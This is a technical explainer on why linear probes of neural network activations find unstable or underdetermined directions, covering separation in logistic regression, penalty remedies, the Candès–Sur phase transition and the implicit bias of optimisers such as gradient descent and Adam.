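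The mismatch can be far greater in a typical probe. If a concept's direction were random relative to 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the closest vector in their span would have a cosine of only about 0.22 with that direction. The cosine is probably higher for real concepts, because researchers choose examples that differ in the concept.

Even within the span, many directions separate the examples. If the activations are linearly independent, then for any positive numbers m₁, …, mₙ, exactly one w in the span gives each example i a score of yᵢmᵢ. For instance, if a positive example is at (1, 0, 0) and a negative one is at (0, 1, 0), both (10, −1, 0) and (1, −10, 0) lie in the span and separate the examples. The cosine between these two directions is 0.20.

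The direction depends on the training method. Minimum-norm interpolation sets every mᵢ to 1. The perceptron stops at an arbitrary point in the cone, as *On Quantum Perceptron Learning via Quantum Search* (2025) notes. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin direction, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as one of infinitely many solutions with no training errors.

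### Why two probes disagree

Two probes for the same concept may point in different directions because the data do not determine a single direction, because the sample is noisy, or because the training methods optimize different objectives. More data reduce the disagreement only in the first two cases.

When the data do not determine the direction, two methods can find different separators from the same examples. Additional examples narrow the cone and usually shrink the null space. If all activations from a source lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, the null space never shrinks below d − 100 dimensions, but those last d − 100 dimensions do not affect the scores of new activations from that source.

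Changing the examples while keeping the method the same reveals sampling noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a test of this with 150 probes, across 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the examples each time, and compared the two least similar weight vectors. The median cosine for this pair was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the difference of means, it was 0.99 in both models. Any two of the five training sets shared about three quarters of their examples, so independent samples would probably have given lower figures.

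Two methods that estimate different things would give different directions even with unlimited data. A classifier, for example, may put weight on a coordinate only to cancel noise that it shares with a more informative one. In the same 150 probes, the median cosine between the weight vector and an estimate of how activations change with the label was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. That estimate had nearly the same direction as the difference of means. Each direction varied far less between training sets than the two differed from each other, so sampling noise cannot explain most of the gap. A likely cause is that the methods estimate different things, though the comparison does not rule out a contribution from directions that the data did not constrain.

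When examples are few, agreement between methods is also poor evidence that the data fix the direction. In the image probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, logistic regression and the difference of means gave almost identical directions with 10 data points but distinct ones with 50. Both methods may stay in the same small span when there are few examples.

Studies often report that probe directions disagree without giving enough detail to identify the cause. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve puzzles such as mazes, and several of its maze probes reached 78 to 85 percent accuracy even though their directions were unstable across random seeds. A seed can affect the starting weights, the choice of examples or both, so the directions could be unstable because the data don't determine them or because of sampling noise.

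### A precedent from breast cancer research

Cancer researchers had a similar problem in the early 2000s. Several groups measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours and published lists of genes, called signatures, that predicted how patients would fare. The lists had little in common. One contained 456 genes and another 231, but only 17 appeared in both.

The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and methods, any of which might have explained the mismatch. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) removed these differences by applying one method to one dataset, which covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. The method ranked genes by how strongly their activity correlated with whether the patient stayed free of metastases for five years, and kept the top 70.

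The researchers first varied the patients, repeatedly drawing training groups of 77 from the 96. Any two groups shared at least 58 patients, yet their top-70 lists had only 33.7 genes in common on average. When they drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent samples more closely, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

They then kept one training group fixed and built classifiers from genes further down the ranking. Seven other sets of 70 genes, including those ranked 701 to 770, predicted outcomes as well as the top 70. They also divided the patients into training and test groups another 1,000 times. In more than 70 percent of these divisions, at least one alternative set did as well as the top 70.

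Changing the patients changed the gene list because of sampling noise, and the seven alternative sets showed that different lists could predict successfully even with the same patients. The parallel with probes is imperfect because the method ranked genes one at a time and its classifiers made errors. As many as 1,234 genes correlated with the outcome, the strongest at about 0.3 to 0.5, and sampling noise in each correlation was about 0.1, so small fluctuations could reshuffle the ranking. This is a more specific cause than a shortage of patients relative to genes. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany later estimated in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* that two lists would typically share half their genes only if each study had several thousand patients.

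### Undetermined, unstable or meaningless

Calling a probe direction arbitrary may mean that it is undetermined, unstable or meaningless. A direction is undetermined if other directions fit the examples equally well, and unstable if it changes a lot when the examples change. A direction can be undetermined without being unstable, or the reverse. The difference of means may barely move from sample to sample even when many other directions separate the same examples. If the classes overlap slightly, the logistic loss may have a single lowest point that shifts considerably with each new sample.

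A direction with these properties can still be meaningful. The gene lists were unstable, but they carried information about the disease. Their overlap of 12.2 genes was about fifteen times the average of 0.8 expected for two random lists of 70 genes out of 5,852.

It is harder to establish what that information was about. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested randomly chosen sets of genes on 295 patients. More than 90 percent of the sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival, mainly because much of the tumours' gene activity tracks how fast cells multiply. Adjusting for this removed almost all of the association. A signature named after some other biological mechanism could therefore predict survival even if that mechanism played no part in the disease. A probe can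 mislead in the same way, as when the horse probe responded to the settings in which horses tend to appear.

Gene signatures with few genes in common may still reflect the same biology. *Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures* compared 33 signatures and found that their genes, though different, often had similar functions or belonged to the same pathways. Similarly, two probes with low cosine similarity may respond to the same property of the input, though their weights alone would not show this.

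## What happens to logistic regression when the data are separated?

When the data are separable, the logistic loss has no minimum, so logistic regression without a penalty has no solution. Its weights keep growing for as long as the optimiser runs. In the early 1980s, statisticians worked out when this happens, but they still disagree about the best remedy.

### Three kinds of data

Logistic regression fits its weights by maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the observed labels, which is the product of the probabilities for each example's label. Its negative logarithm is the sum of the examples' logistic losses, so the weights that maximize the likelihood also minimize the total loss.

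*On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) showed that whether such weights exist depends on which of three cases the data fall into. In complete separation, some hyperplane has every example strictly on its correct side, which is what linear separability has meant so far. In quasi-complete separation, no hyperplane does this, but some hyperplane has a few examples of both classes exactly on it and none on the wrong side. In overlap, every hyperplane has at least one example on the wrong side.

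One feature is enough to show all three. The first two datasets below each use the first feature from an example on UCLA's statistical software help page *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression*.

| Case | Negative examples at | Positive examples at | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 5, 6, 10, 11 | falls towards 0, never reaches it |
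| Quasi-complete separation | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 11 | falls towards 1.91, never reaches it |
| Overlap | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | lowest value 2.48, at w = 1.21 |

In the quasi-complete dataset, two negative examples and one positive example share the value 3. The lowest total loss a model can reach on these three is 1.91, by predicting a probability of one third for the positive class. The loss on the other seven examples shrinks towards zero as the weight grows.

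Quasi-complete separation usually comes from features with few possible values, such as yes-or-no answers. It can occur in a probe when two identical activations have opposite labels and a hyperplane through them separates the rest. Otherwise, separation in a probe is almost always complete.

### Why the likelihood has no maximum

In the first dataset, any boundary between 3 and 5 separates the examples. Keeping the boundary at 4 and doubling the weights gives these values:

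| w | b | Total loss | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −8 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 4 | −16 | 0.055 | 0.95 |
| 8 | −32 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The same happens with any separator. Let sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), which is positive for every example if w and b separate the data. Doubling w and b changes each example's loss from log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) to log(1 + exp(−2sᵢ)), which is smaller, so the likelihood rises.

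This rules out a maximum at separating weights, but the maximum might still lie at weights that make errors. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, rule this out too by moving from an arbitrary starting point along a separating direction. Suppose the starting point is w and b, and a separator has weights v and intercept c. Moving to w + kv and b + kc, for some positive k, raises each sᵢ by k·yᵢ(v·xᵢ + c), which is positive, so the total loss falls. Since this works from every starting point, no finite weights minimize the loss. Under quasi-complete separation some sᵢ stay the same, but none falls and at least one rises, so the conclusion still holds.

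Scaling up any separator brings the loss as close to zero as we like. This is true even of two separators that point in almost opposite directions, so maximum likelihood alone does not select a probe direction. Correia and colleagues conclude that complete separation makes meaningful estimation impossible. Under quasi-complete separation, some coefficients may still have finite estimates.

### Symptoms in software

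On separable data, the optimiser stops at an arbitrary point. Each example's weight in the gradient of the loss is 1/(1 + exp(sᵢ)), which is below 0.00005 once sᵢ reaches 10. As these weights shrink, progress becomes slow enough to trigger the stopping rule.

UCLA fitted the completely separated examples, with a second feature added, in four statistical packages. The versions are old, but they show how differently packages can respond to separation.

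| Package | Coefficients | Standard errors | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS 9.2 | 4.49 and 2.40 | 12.7 and 28.0 | complete separation; validity questionable |
| SPSS 18 | none | none | perfect fit; solution not unique |
| Stata 11 | none | none | first feature predicts the data perfectly |
| R 2.11.1 | 15.3 and 6.24 | 27,363 and 81,544 | fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 |

SAS and R were minimising the same loss on the same eight examples, but their coefficient vectors differ in direction as well as length. The directions are about 6 degrees apart, presumably because the programs stopped at different points.

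The standard errors are huge because software calculates them from the curvature of the loss at the reported weights. An example with predicted probability p contributes to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The loss is then nearly flat, so the data appear to provide almost no information about the coefficients.

This can make significance tests misleading. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) estimates the strength of basketball teams from 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R estimated their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs at −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. A standard significance test then finds no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

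An infinite coefficient does not always look suspicious either. Correia and colleagues refitted a model of international trade with 910 separate effects of trade agreements. The software reported a finite value for one effect whose true estimate was infinite. That value was the largest of the 910, but it did not stand out because other values were also extreme.

Researchers who train probes may never see these symptoms. Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard tool in Python, applies a ridge penalty by default, according to its documentation, and users must set the parameter C to infinity to remove it. The fitted object also contains no standard errors.

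### Detection by linear programming

Large coefficients are only a hint of separation, while a linear program gives a definite answer, up to numerical precision. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, use this one:

maximise Σ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)
subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 0 for every i, with b and every weight between −1 and 1.

The constraints allow no example on the wrong side. Setting all the weights to zero always satisfies them and gives a sum of zero. If the maximum is above zero, the solution defines a hyperplane that separates the data completely or quasi-completely. If the maximum is zero, the data overlap, provided no feature is redundant. The limits of −1 and 1 keep the sum from growing without bound.

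For the quasi-complete dataset above, the solution is w = ⅓ and b = −1, with a sum of 8. For the overlapping dataset, only w = b = 0 satisfies the constraints. To test for complete separation, we can replace the constraints with yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 and drop the limits on the weights. The new constraints have a solution if and only if the data are completely separable, because we can scale any separator so that its smallest score is 1.

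Konis's 2007 thesis, *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models*, showed that such a check can be fast enough for routine use. *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression* (Kosmidis and Schumacher, 2020) applies Konis's methods to a study of endometrial cancer with three risk factors. Ordinary software had reported a coefficient of 18.19 for one of them, with a standard error of 1,716. The linear program showed that the maximum likelihood estimate of this coefficient is infinite and that the other two are finite.

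Checking whether the data are separable is feasible for probes. Candès and Sur ran this check many times on simulated data with 4,000 examples and up to 2,400 features. The check is unnecessary when the activations are linearly independent, because some hyperplane then separates them however they are labeled.

### Remedies and the information they add

One remedy is to remove the feature that causes the separation, but this often discards the strongest predictor. In a probe, thousands of coordinates may produce the separation together, leaving no single feature to remove. The other common remedies keep all the features and change the function that logistic regression maximises.

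A small example shows how much the answer then depends on the method. Suppose five positive examples are at x = 1, five negative ones are at x = −1, and b = 0. The likelihood is (1/(1 + exp(−w)))¹⁰, which keeps increasing as w grows.

| Method | w | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 100% |
| Firth's penalty | 3.04 | 95% |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 3.21 | 96% |
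| Ridge penalty, λ = 1 | 1.63 | 84% |

All four methods use the same ten examples, so the finite values differ entirely because of what each method adds to the data. *Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020) describes the Bayesian remedy as supplying some information about every coefficient, including those that the data alone do not identify.

David Firth's method, published in 1993, maximises

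log-likelihood + ½ log det(XᵀWX),

where X has the activations as its rows and an extra column of ones for the intercept, and W is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The added term is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that statisticians derive from the model itself. In the minimal example the determinant is 10p(1 − p), so the term has the same effect as adding half an example that the model gets right and half an example that it gets wrong. The estimate is therefore log(10.5/0.5) = 3.04.

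Firth designed the penalty to reduce bias in estimated coefficients, and others later noticed that it also kept them finite. Kosmidis and Firth proved that this always happens if no column of X is a weighted sum of the others. Infinite weights would push the determinant to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so they cannot be optimal. The penalty is weakest when all weights are zero, so it pulls predictions towards 50 percent.

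Most of the probes described so far do not meet the condition on X. When n is at most d, the d + 1 columns of X cannot be linearly independent, so the determinant is zero for every choice of weights. Firth's penalty is then undefined unless the researcher first reduces the number of features.

Weakly informative priors assume that very large effects are rare. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) observe that a typical change in one input rarely moves the score by more than 5, and a change of 5 would raise a probability from 1 to 50 percent. They therefore rescale each non-binary input to a standard deviation of 0.5 and give its coefficient a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero with scale 2.5.

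The Cauchy prior's heavy tails can leave a coefficient with no posterior mean. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, proved that this happens when a single feature separates the data by its sign, although the coefficient's most probable value is still finite. They found that normal priors gave more reasonable coefficients than Cauchy priors under separation, with competitive predictions.

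A prior on the coefficients that is mild for three inputs can be extreme for 4,096. Suppose each coefficient has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, and each input has a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior standard deviation of a typical score is then 0.5 × √4,096 = 32, so the prior alone implies that almost every predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)‖w‖² from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to putting a normal prior with variance 1/λ on each weight. The penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so the best weights are finite, and they are unique even when d exceeds n. This makes ridge the practical choice for most probes. It assumes that, before we see the labels, all directions are equally plausible in the units in which the activations happen to be stored. The penalty also affects which direction the probe finds.

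Exact logistic regression adds no such assumption. To study one coefficient, it compares the observed labels with all other labellings that give the same totals for the remaining features. In the minimal example, it gives a lower 95 percent limit of 1.05 for w and no upper limit, which accurately summarizes ten examples without an error. UCLA recommends exact methods only for small datasets and models. They fail for probes because two different labellings of continuous activations almost never give the same totals, so there are no other labellings to compare with the observed one.

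### Do default penalties hide the problem?

A blogger writing as W. D. objected to scikit-learn's default ridge penalty, partly because users might not realise it was there. Gelman (2019) replied in *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn*. He agreed that software should state its defaults clearly and that users should rescale their features first, but defended having a penalty. He argued that separation causes problems without one, and that very weak priors give noisy estimates.

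The epidemiologist Sander Greenland replied that even the weakest priors in use fix separation, so separation does not justify a strong one. He preferred a default prior carrying about as much information as two observations, which users could strengthen if they had background knowledge. He also warned that users would defend their results by saying they had followed accepted defaults, and Gelman conceded that this was a problem. One commenter wanted the software not to run until the user had chosen a prior. Another distinguished defaults that affect how a program computes an answer from those that change the answer.

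Greenland limited his criticism to research on causes and risk factors, and excluded classifiers built purely for prediction. Probes are used for both prediction and interpretation. For a probe used as a detector, a default penalty is easy to defend because held-out accuracy shows whether it works. Greenland's criticism is more relevant to researchers who interpret a probe's weights. Under complete separation, those weights are finite only because of the penalty or because training stopped early.

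### The Candès–Sur phase transition

If the labels are not perfectly predictable, adding examples eventually makes the classes overlap. Candès and Sur calculated how many examples this takes when the features are Gaussian and the labels follow a logistic model. They let d and n grow with d/n approaching a constant κ. Whether the classes overlap then depends on κ, the balance of the labels, and the signal strength γ, which is the standard deviation of the true scores.

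For balanced labels, the boundary is

h(γ) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²],

where (a)₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Z is a standard normal variable, and V is the product of a label, +1 or −1, and the standardised true score of its example. If κ is above h(γ), the probability that a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists tends to 0. If κ is below h(γ), it tends to 1.

Without signal, V is also a standard normal variable, independent of Z. The difference tV − Z is symmetric around zero with variance t² + 1, so the expectation is (t² + 1)/2. Its minimum is ½, at t = 0, which matches Cover's two examples per weight. With a very strong signal, V is almost always positive, so a large negative t makes tV − Z negative nearly every time, and the boundary falls towards zero.

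Getting a finite estimate takes more examples when the features predict the labels better, because a strong signal leaves few examples on the wrong side of the true boundary, and the many spare dimensions make those few easy to fit. Unbalanced labels also lower the threshold in κ above which no finite estimate exists. With 90 percent positive labels and no signal, the threshold is κ = 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the estimate existed in every run below κ = 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

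For a probe with d = 4,096, the formula gives the following thresholds:

| Labels | Boundary κ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no signal | 0.5 | 8,200 |
| 90 percent positive, no signal | 0.255 | 16,000 |
| Balanced, best possible accuracy 89% (γ = 5) | 0.185 | 22,000 |
| Balanced, best possible accuracy 99% (γ ≈ 55) | 0.018 | over 200,000 |

The probes described so far with a known n had between 100 and 1,000 examples, far too few by this standard.

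Correlations between features do not affect the boundary as long as no feature is redundant, so activations with few effective dimensions may still need this many examples.

Real activations are not Gaussian, but *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (Tang and Ye, 2020) extends the result to elliptical distributions, which keep the Gaussian's elliptical contours but can have heavier tails. The boundary has the same form under some technical conditions, though the formula may fail when the tails are very heavy, as in a log-normal distribution. For real activations, the numbers in the table are rough guides.

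### Finite estimates can still be inaccurate

If the data are not separable, the maximum likelihood estimate is finite, but it may be far from the true coefficients. When the number of features d is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples n, maximum likelihood overestimates the size of the coefficients, and collecting more data does not remove this bias if d grows in proportion to n.

Firth's penalty corrects much of the error in the size of the coefficients. In simulations with 2,000 examples, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, found that the penalized coefficients were about the right size on average wherever the maximum-likelihood estimate existed, but too small where it did not. For κ = 0.5, balanced labels and γ = 10, a formula fitted to their results gives coefficients about a fifth of their true size. They propose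 dividing the coefficients by this factor, which they support with further simulations but have not proved. This correction does not change a probe's direction, because it divides every weight by the same number.

Logistic regression can have a finite estimate even when the labels are random. If 9,000 activations in general position in 4,096 dimensions are labelled by coin toss, the classes almost certainly overlap. The logistic loss then has a single minimum, so every optimiser that runs to convergence finds the same direction. But the labels reflect no concept, and a new set of coin tosses would give a direction almost perpendicular to the first.

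## Which direction does training reach when no penalty is set?

Without a penalty, the weights of logistic regression grow without limit on separable data, but under gradient descent their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training example. The approach is so slow that a practical training run usually stops well short of that direction. Other optimisers approach different directions.

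### Margin and support vectors

Set b = 0 for now. The margin of a weight vector w is

margin(w) = min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖.

When w separates the examples, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest example. The formula for this distance divides by the Euclidean length ‖w‖, so multiplying the weights by ten does not change the margin. The max-margin direction is the one with the largest margin.

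We can also find it by fixing the smallest score at 1 and looking for the shortest weights:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The solution, ŵ, has margin 1/‖ŵ‖. A support vector machine that allows no errors solves the same problem. The support vectors are the examples whose signed score yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) is exactly 1. They alone determine ŵ, so moving any other example doesn't change ŵ as long as that example's signed score stays above 1.

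*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that the max-margin direction is unique. Suppose two different unit vectors both had the largest margin. Their average would give every example a signed score at least that large, but its length would be less than one. Scaling it up to unit length would then give a larger margin, which is a contradiction.

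In high dimensions, it is often the case that every training example is a support vector. All the signed scores are then exactly 1, and ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator.

### Why gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

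The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and the exceptions have probability zero if the activations come from a continuous distribution. Even in those exceptions, ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The first term therefore eventually dominates, and the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

The theorem assumes separable examples, b = 0, a fixed and sufficiently small step size, and a smooth loss that decreases to zero exponentially, as the logistic loss does. It holds from any starting point. Wu and colleagues note that later techniques extend the convergence to any fixed step size.

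The logistic loss is convex and has no minimum on separable data, so its gradient is never zero at finite weights. But because the loss is smooth, gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient towards zero. This can happen only if the signed score sᵢ of every example grows without limit.

Each step adds a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ to w, and once the scores sᵢ are large, the weight on example i is proportional to exp(−sᵢ). If one example scores 10 and another scores 20, the second gets about 1/22,000 of the first's weight. Doubling w doubles both scores, and the ratio falls to about 1/500,000,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction of the steps.

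As the weights grow, these later steps swamp everything that came before. The limiting direction must therefore be a combination of the closest examples with non-negative coefficients. Scaled so that the smallest signed score is 1, it satisfies

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever example i has a signed score above 1.

These are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine. To see that they are sufficient, let v be any other vector that gives every example a signed score of at least 1. Then

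v·w = Σ αᵢyᵢ(v·xᵢ) ≥ Σ αᵢ = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = ‖w‖².

Since v·w is at most ‖v‖‖w‖, v cannot be shorter than w, so w is ŵ. This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which the full proof establishes.

The logarithm also comes from the exponential tail. The smallest score s grows at a rate proportional to exp(−s), so s is log t plus a constant.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent need not reach the max-margin direction if the loss shrinks only as a power of the score. The hinge loss is zero for any example with a signed score of at least 1, so training with it typically stops at finite weights that depend on the starting point.

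### How slow the convergence is

Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, while for almost all datasets the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. The logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand, so going from a thousand steps to a million about halves the bound on the error, and halving it again takes a trillion steps.

We can follow this exactly in a small example. Put a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −2), start from zero weights, and use the exponential loss exp(−s), which has the same tail as the logistic loss. With very small steps, the weights at time t are

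w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

The max-margin solution is ŵ = (1, 0.5).

| Time t | Total loss | Direction of w | Angle to max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 2 | (1, 2) | 36.9° |
| 1 | 0.70 | (1, 1.16) | 22.7° |
| 10 | 0.12 | (1, 0.77) | 11.2° |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | (1, 0.60) | 4.4° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | (1, 0.55) | 2.3° |

The weights separate the two examples from the first step on, so training accuracy is 100 percent in every row. Between the last two rows, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand and the angle halves.

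Nacson and colleagues found that, with fixed steps, no other loss tail in the family they analysed approaches the largest margin faster than the exponential one. Progress is still slow because the gradient vanishes as the scores grow. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient compensates for this. For the exponential loss, it improves the bound on the gap to the largest margin after t steps from 1/log t to log t/√t. After a million steps, these expressions equal 0.072 and 0.014, ignoring constants.

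### Stopping time and starting point

Training runs end after finitely many steps, so the probe's direction depends on when training stops. In the example above, the probe starts out along (1, 2), the difference of means. The first step follows the difference of means for any balanced dataset if b = 0 and the weights start at zero, because every example then contributes equally to that step. Longer training turns the probe from this direction towards the max-margin direction.

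Stopping training based on held-out loss can give a different direction from stopping based on held-out error. If the max-margin probe misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually rises in proportion to log t, because the score for that example becomes more wrong as the weights grow. Accuracy may still improve while this happens. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image network, its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while its held-out error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. They recommend monitoring the error rather than the loss. A researcher who follows this advice will report a later direction than one who stops when the held-out loss starts to rise.

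But training for longer does not always help. Wu and colleagues studied Gaussian features with labels from a noisy logistic model. The underlying classes overlap, but d is large enough that the training examples are separable. In a simulation with d = 2,000 and n = 1,000, the error on new data was lowest partway through training and rose as the probe began to fit every training label.

They also proved that for some problems of this kind, every probe that separates the training examples has an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant divided by √(log n), where n is the number of training examples. Increasing n from a thousand to a trillion only halves that bound. Gradient descent stopped at the right time needs far fewer examples to get close to the best error rate, but in their proof they choose the stopping time using the true weights, which a researcher does not know.

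Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty. For gradient descent from zero with small enough steps of size η, Wu and colleagues compared the weights after t steps with those that minimise the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ηt). The two directions are never more than 45 degrees apart, and on separable data the angle shrinks to zero as t grows, because both converge to the max-margin direction. Before then, the bound allows a cosine similarity as low as 0.71, so stopping early is a rough substitute for choosing a penalty.

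Training can correct the part of the starting weights that lies in the span of the training activations. In the small example, starting at (3, 0) instead of zero changes the direction at t = 1,000 by less than 0.1 degrees. Gradient descent never changes the part outside the span, so that part affects the direction less over time only because the rest of w grows.

Suppose that the starting weights have a component of length 0.6 outside the span of the training data, and that after 1,000 steps the part inside the span has length 1. The cosine between the probe and the max-margin direction is then at most 1/√1.36, or 0.86. A cosine of 0.99 would require the part inside the span to reach a length of 4.2, which takes about four trillion steps if its length grows in proportion to log t. Weights that start at zero have no component outside the span, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

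### The intercept changes the answer

If researchers treat the intercept b as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to the lengthened activations. But the length of the lengthened weight vector includes b, so gradient descent approaches the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² + b² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone, and adding b² can change the direction of w as well as the position of the boundary. For a positive example at (3, 1) and a negative one at (1, 0), the standard solution is w = (0.8, 0.4) with b = −1.8. Gradient descent on the lengthened activations approaches w = (0.5, 1) with b = −1.5. Both solutions score the two examples +1 and −1, but the cosine between their directions is 0.8.

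The two directions differ because these examples lie to one side of the origin, so the boundary between them needs a large b. If we first subtract the average activation, the examples move to (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the best b is zero in both problems, and the directions agree. With more examples, centring may not remove the difference completely.

### Other norms give other directions

The Euclidean norm appears in these results because, of all steps with a given Euclidean length, gradient descent takes the one that reduces the loss most, to a first approximation. Steepest descent applies the same rule with other measures of length. Under the max-norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the best step changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. Under the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, the best step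 changes only the weight whose gradient is largest in absolute value, a method known as coordinate descent.

With b = 0, a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, −2) both have the signed score w₁ + 2w₂, so any w with w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 separates them. The table gives the margin of three such directions under each norm.

| Direction | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | L1 margin | Method that reaches it |
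|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | **2.24** | 2.5 | 1.67 | Gradient descent |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | **3** | 1.5 | Sign updates |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | **2** | Coordinate descent |

The largest value in each column is in bold. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so each method starts at zero and moves in a straight line along its own direction. All three probes classify the training examples perfectly, but they give different results for a new activation at (3, −1). Its score is 1 with weights (1, 2), 2 with (1, 1) and −1 with (0, 1).

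The angles can be much larger in high dimensions. If the two examples are x and −x, where x has 4,096 independent normal coordinates, the Euclidean direction has a cosine of about 0.80 with the max-norm direction and about 0.06 with the L1 direction, which uses a single coordinate.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, on separable data with the exponential loss and b = 0, steepest descent in any norm reaches the largest margin for that norm. This holds from any starting point, as long as the step sizes stay within an upper limit. The limit matters because coordinate descent can miss the largest L1 margin if each step minimizes the loss along its coordinate.

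However, more than one direction may have the largest margin. If the examples are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), every weight vector (1, a) with a between −1 and 1 has the largest max-norm margin, 1. The theorem then guarantees the margin but doesn't determine which of these directions training reaches.

Some optimisers, such as AdaGrad, do not correspond to any fixed norm. AdaGrad divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared values. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that, under mild limits on the step size and starting values, these sums stay finite on separable data. Early gradients therefore permanently affect the scaling, so the final direction can depend on the starting point and step size.

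### Adam

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, updates each weight by

−η m/(√v + ε),

where η is the step size, m is a running average of that weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small stability constant that prevents division by zero. PyTorch, a standard software library, sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default. When the gradient g changes slowly and is much larger than ε, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so the update depends mainly on the sign of g. When g is much smaller than ε, the update is close to −ηg/ε, which is ordinary gradient descent with a larger step.

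Soudry and colleagues had already shown in a two-dimensional experiment that Adam can fail to reach the Euclidean max-margin direction, even after two million epochs. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that, with ε = 0, it reaches the largest max-norm margin instead. They assume that

- the examples are separable and b = 0;
- every step uses the full training set;
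- the step size shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for the steps to add up to infinity, and meets a further technical condition;
- v averages over at least as long a period as m;
- no coordinate of the initial gradient is zero.

Adam also converges faster than gradient descent. If its step size shrinks as 1/√t, the bound on the margin gap falls as t^(−1/4). Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the bound by a factor of 5.6, compared with 2 for gradient descent with a fixed step size.

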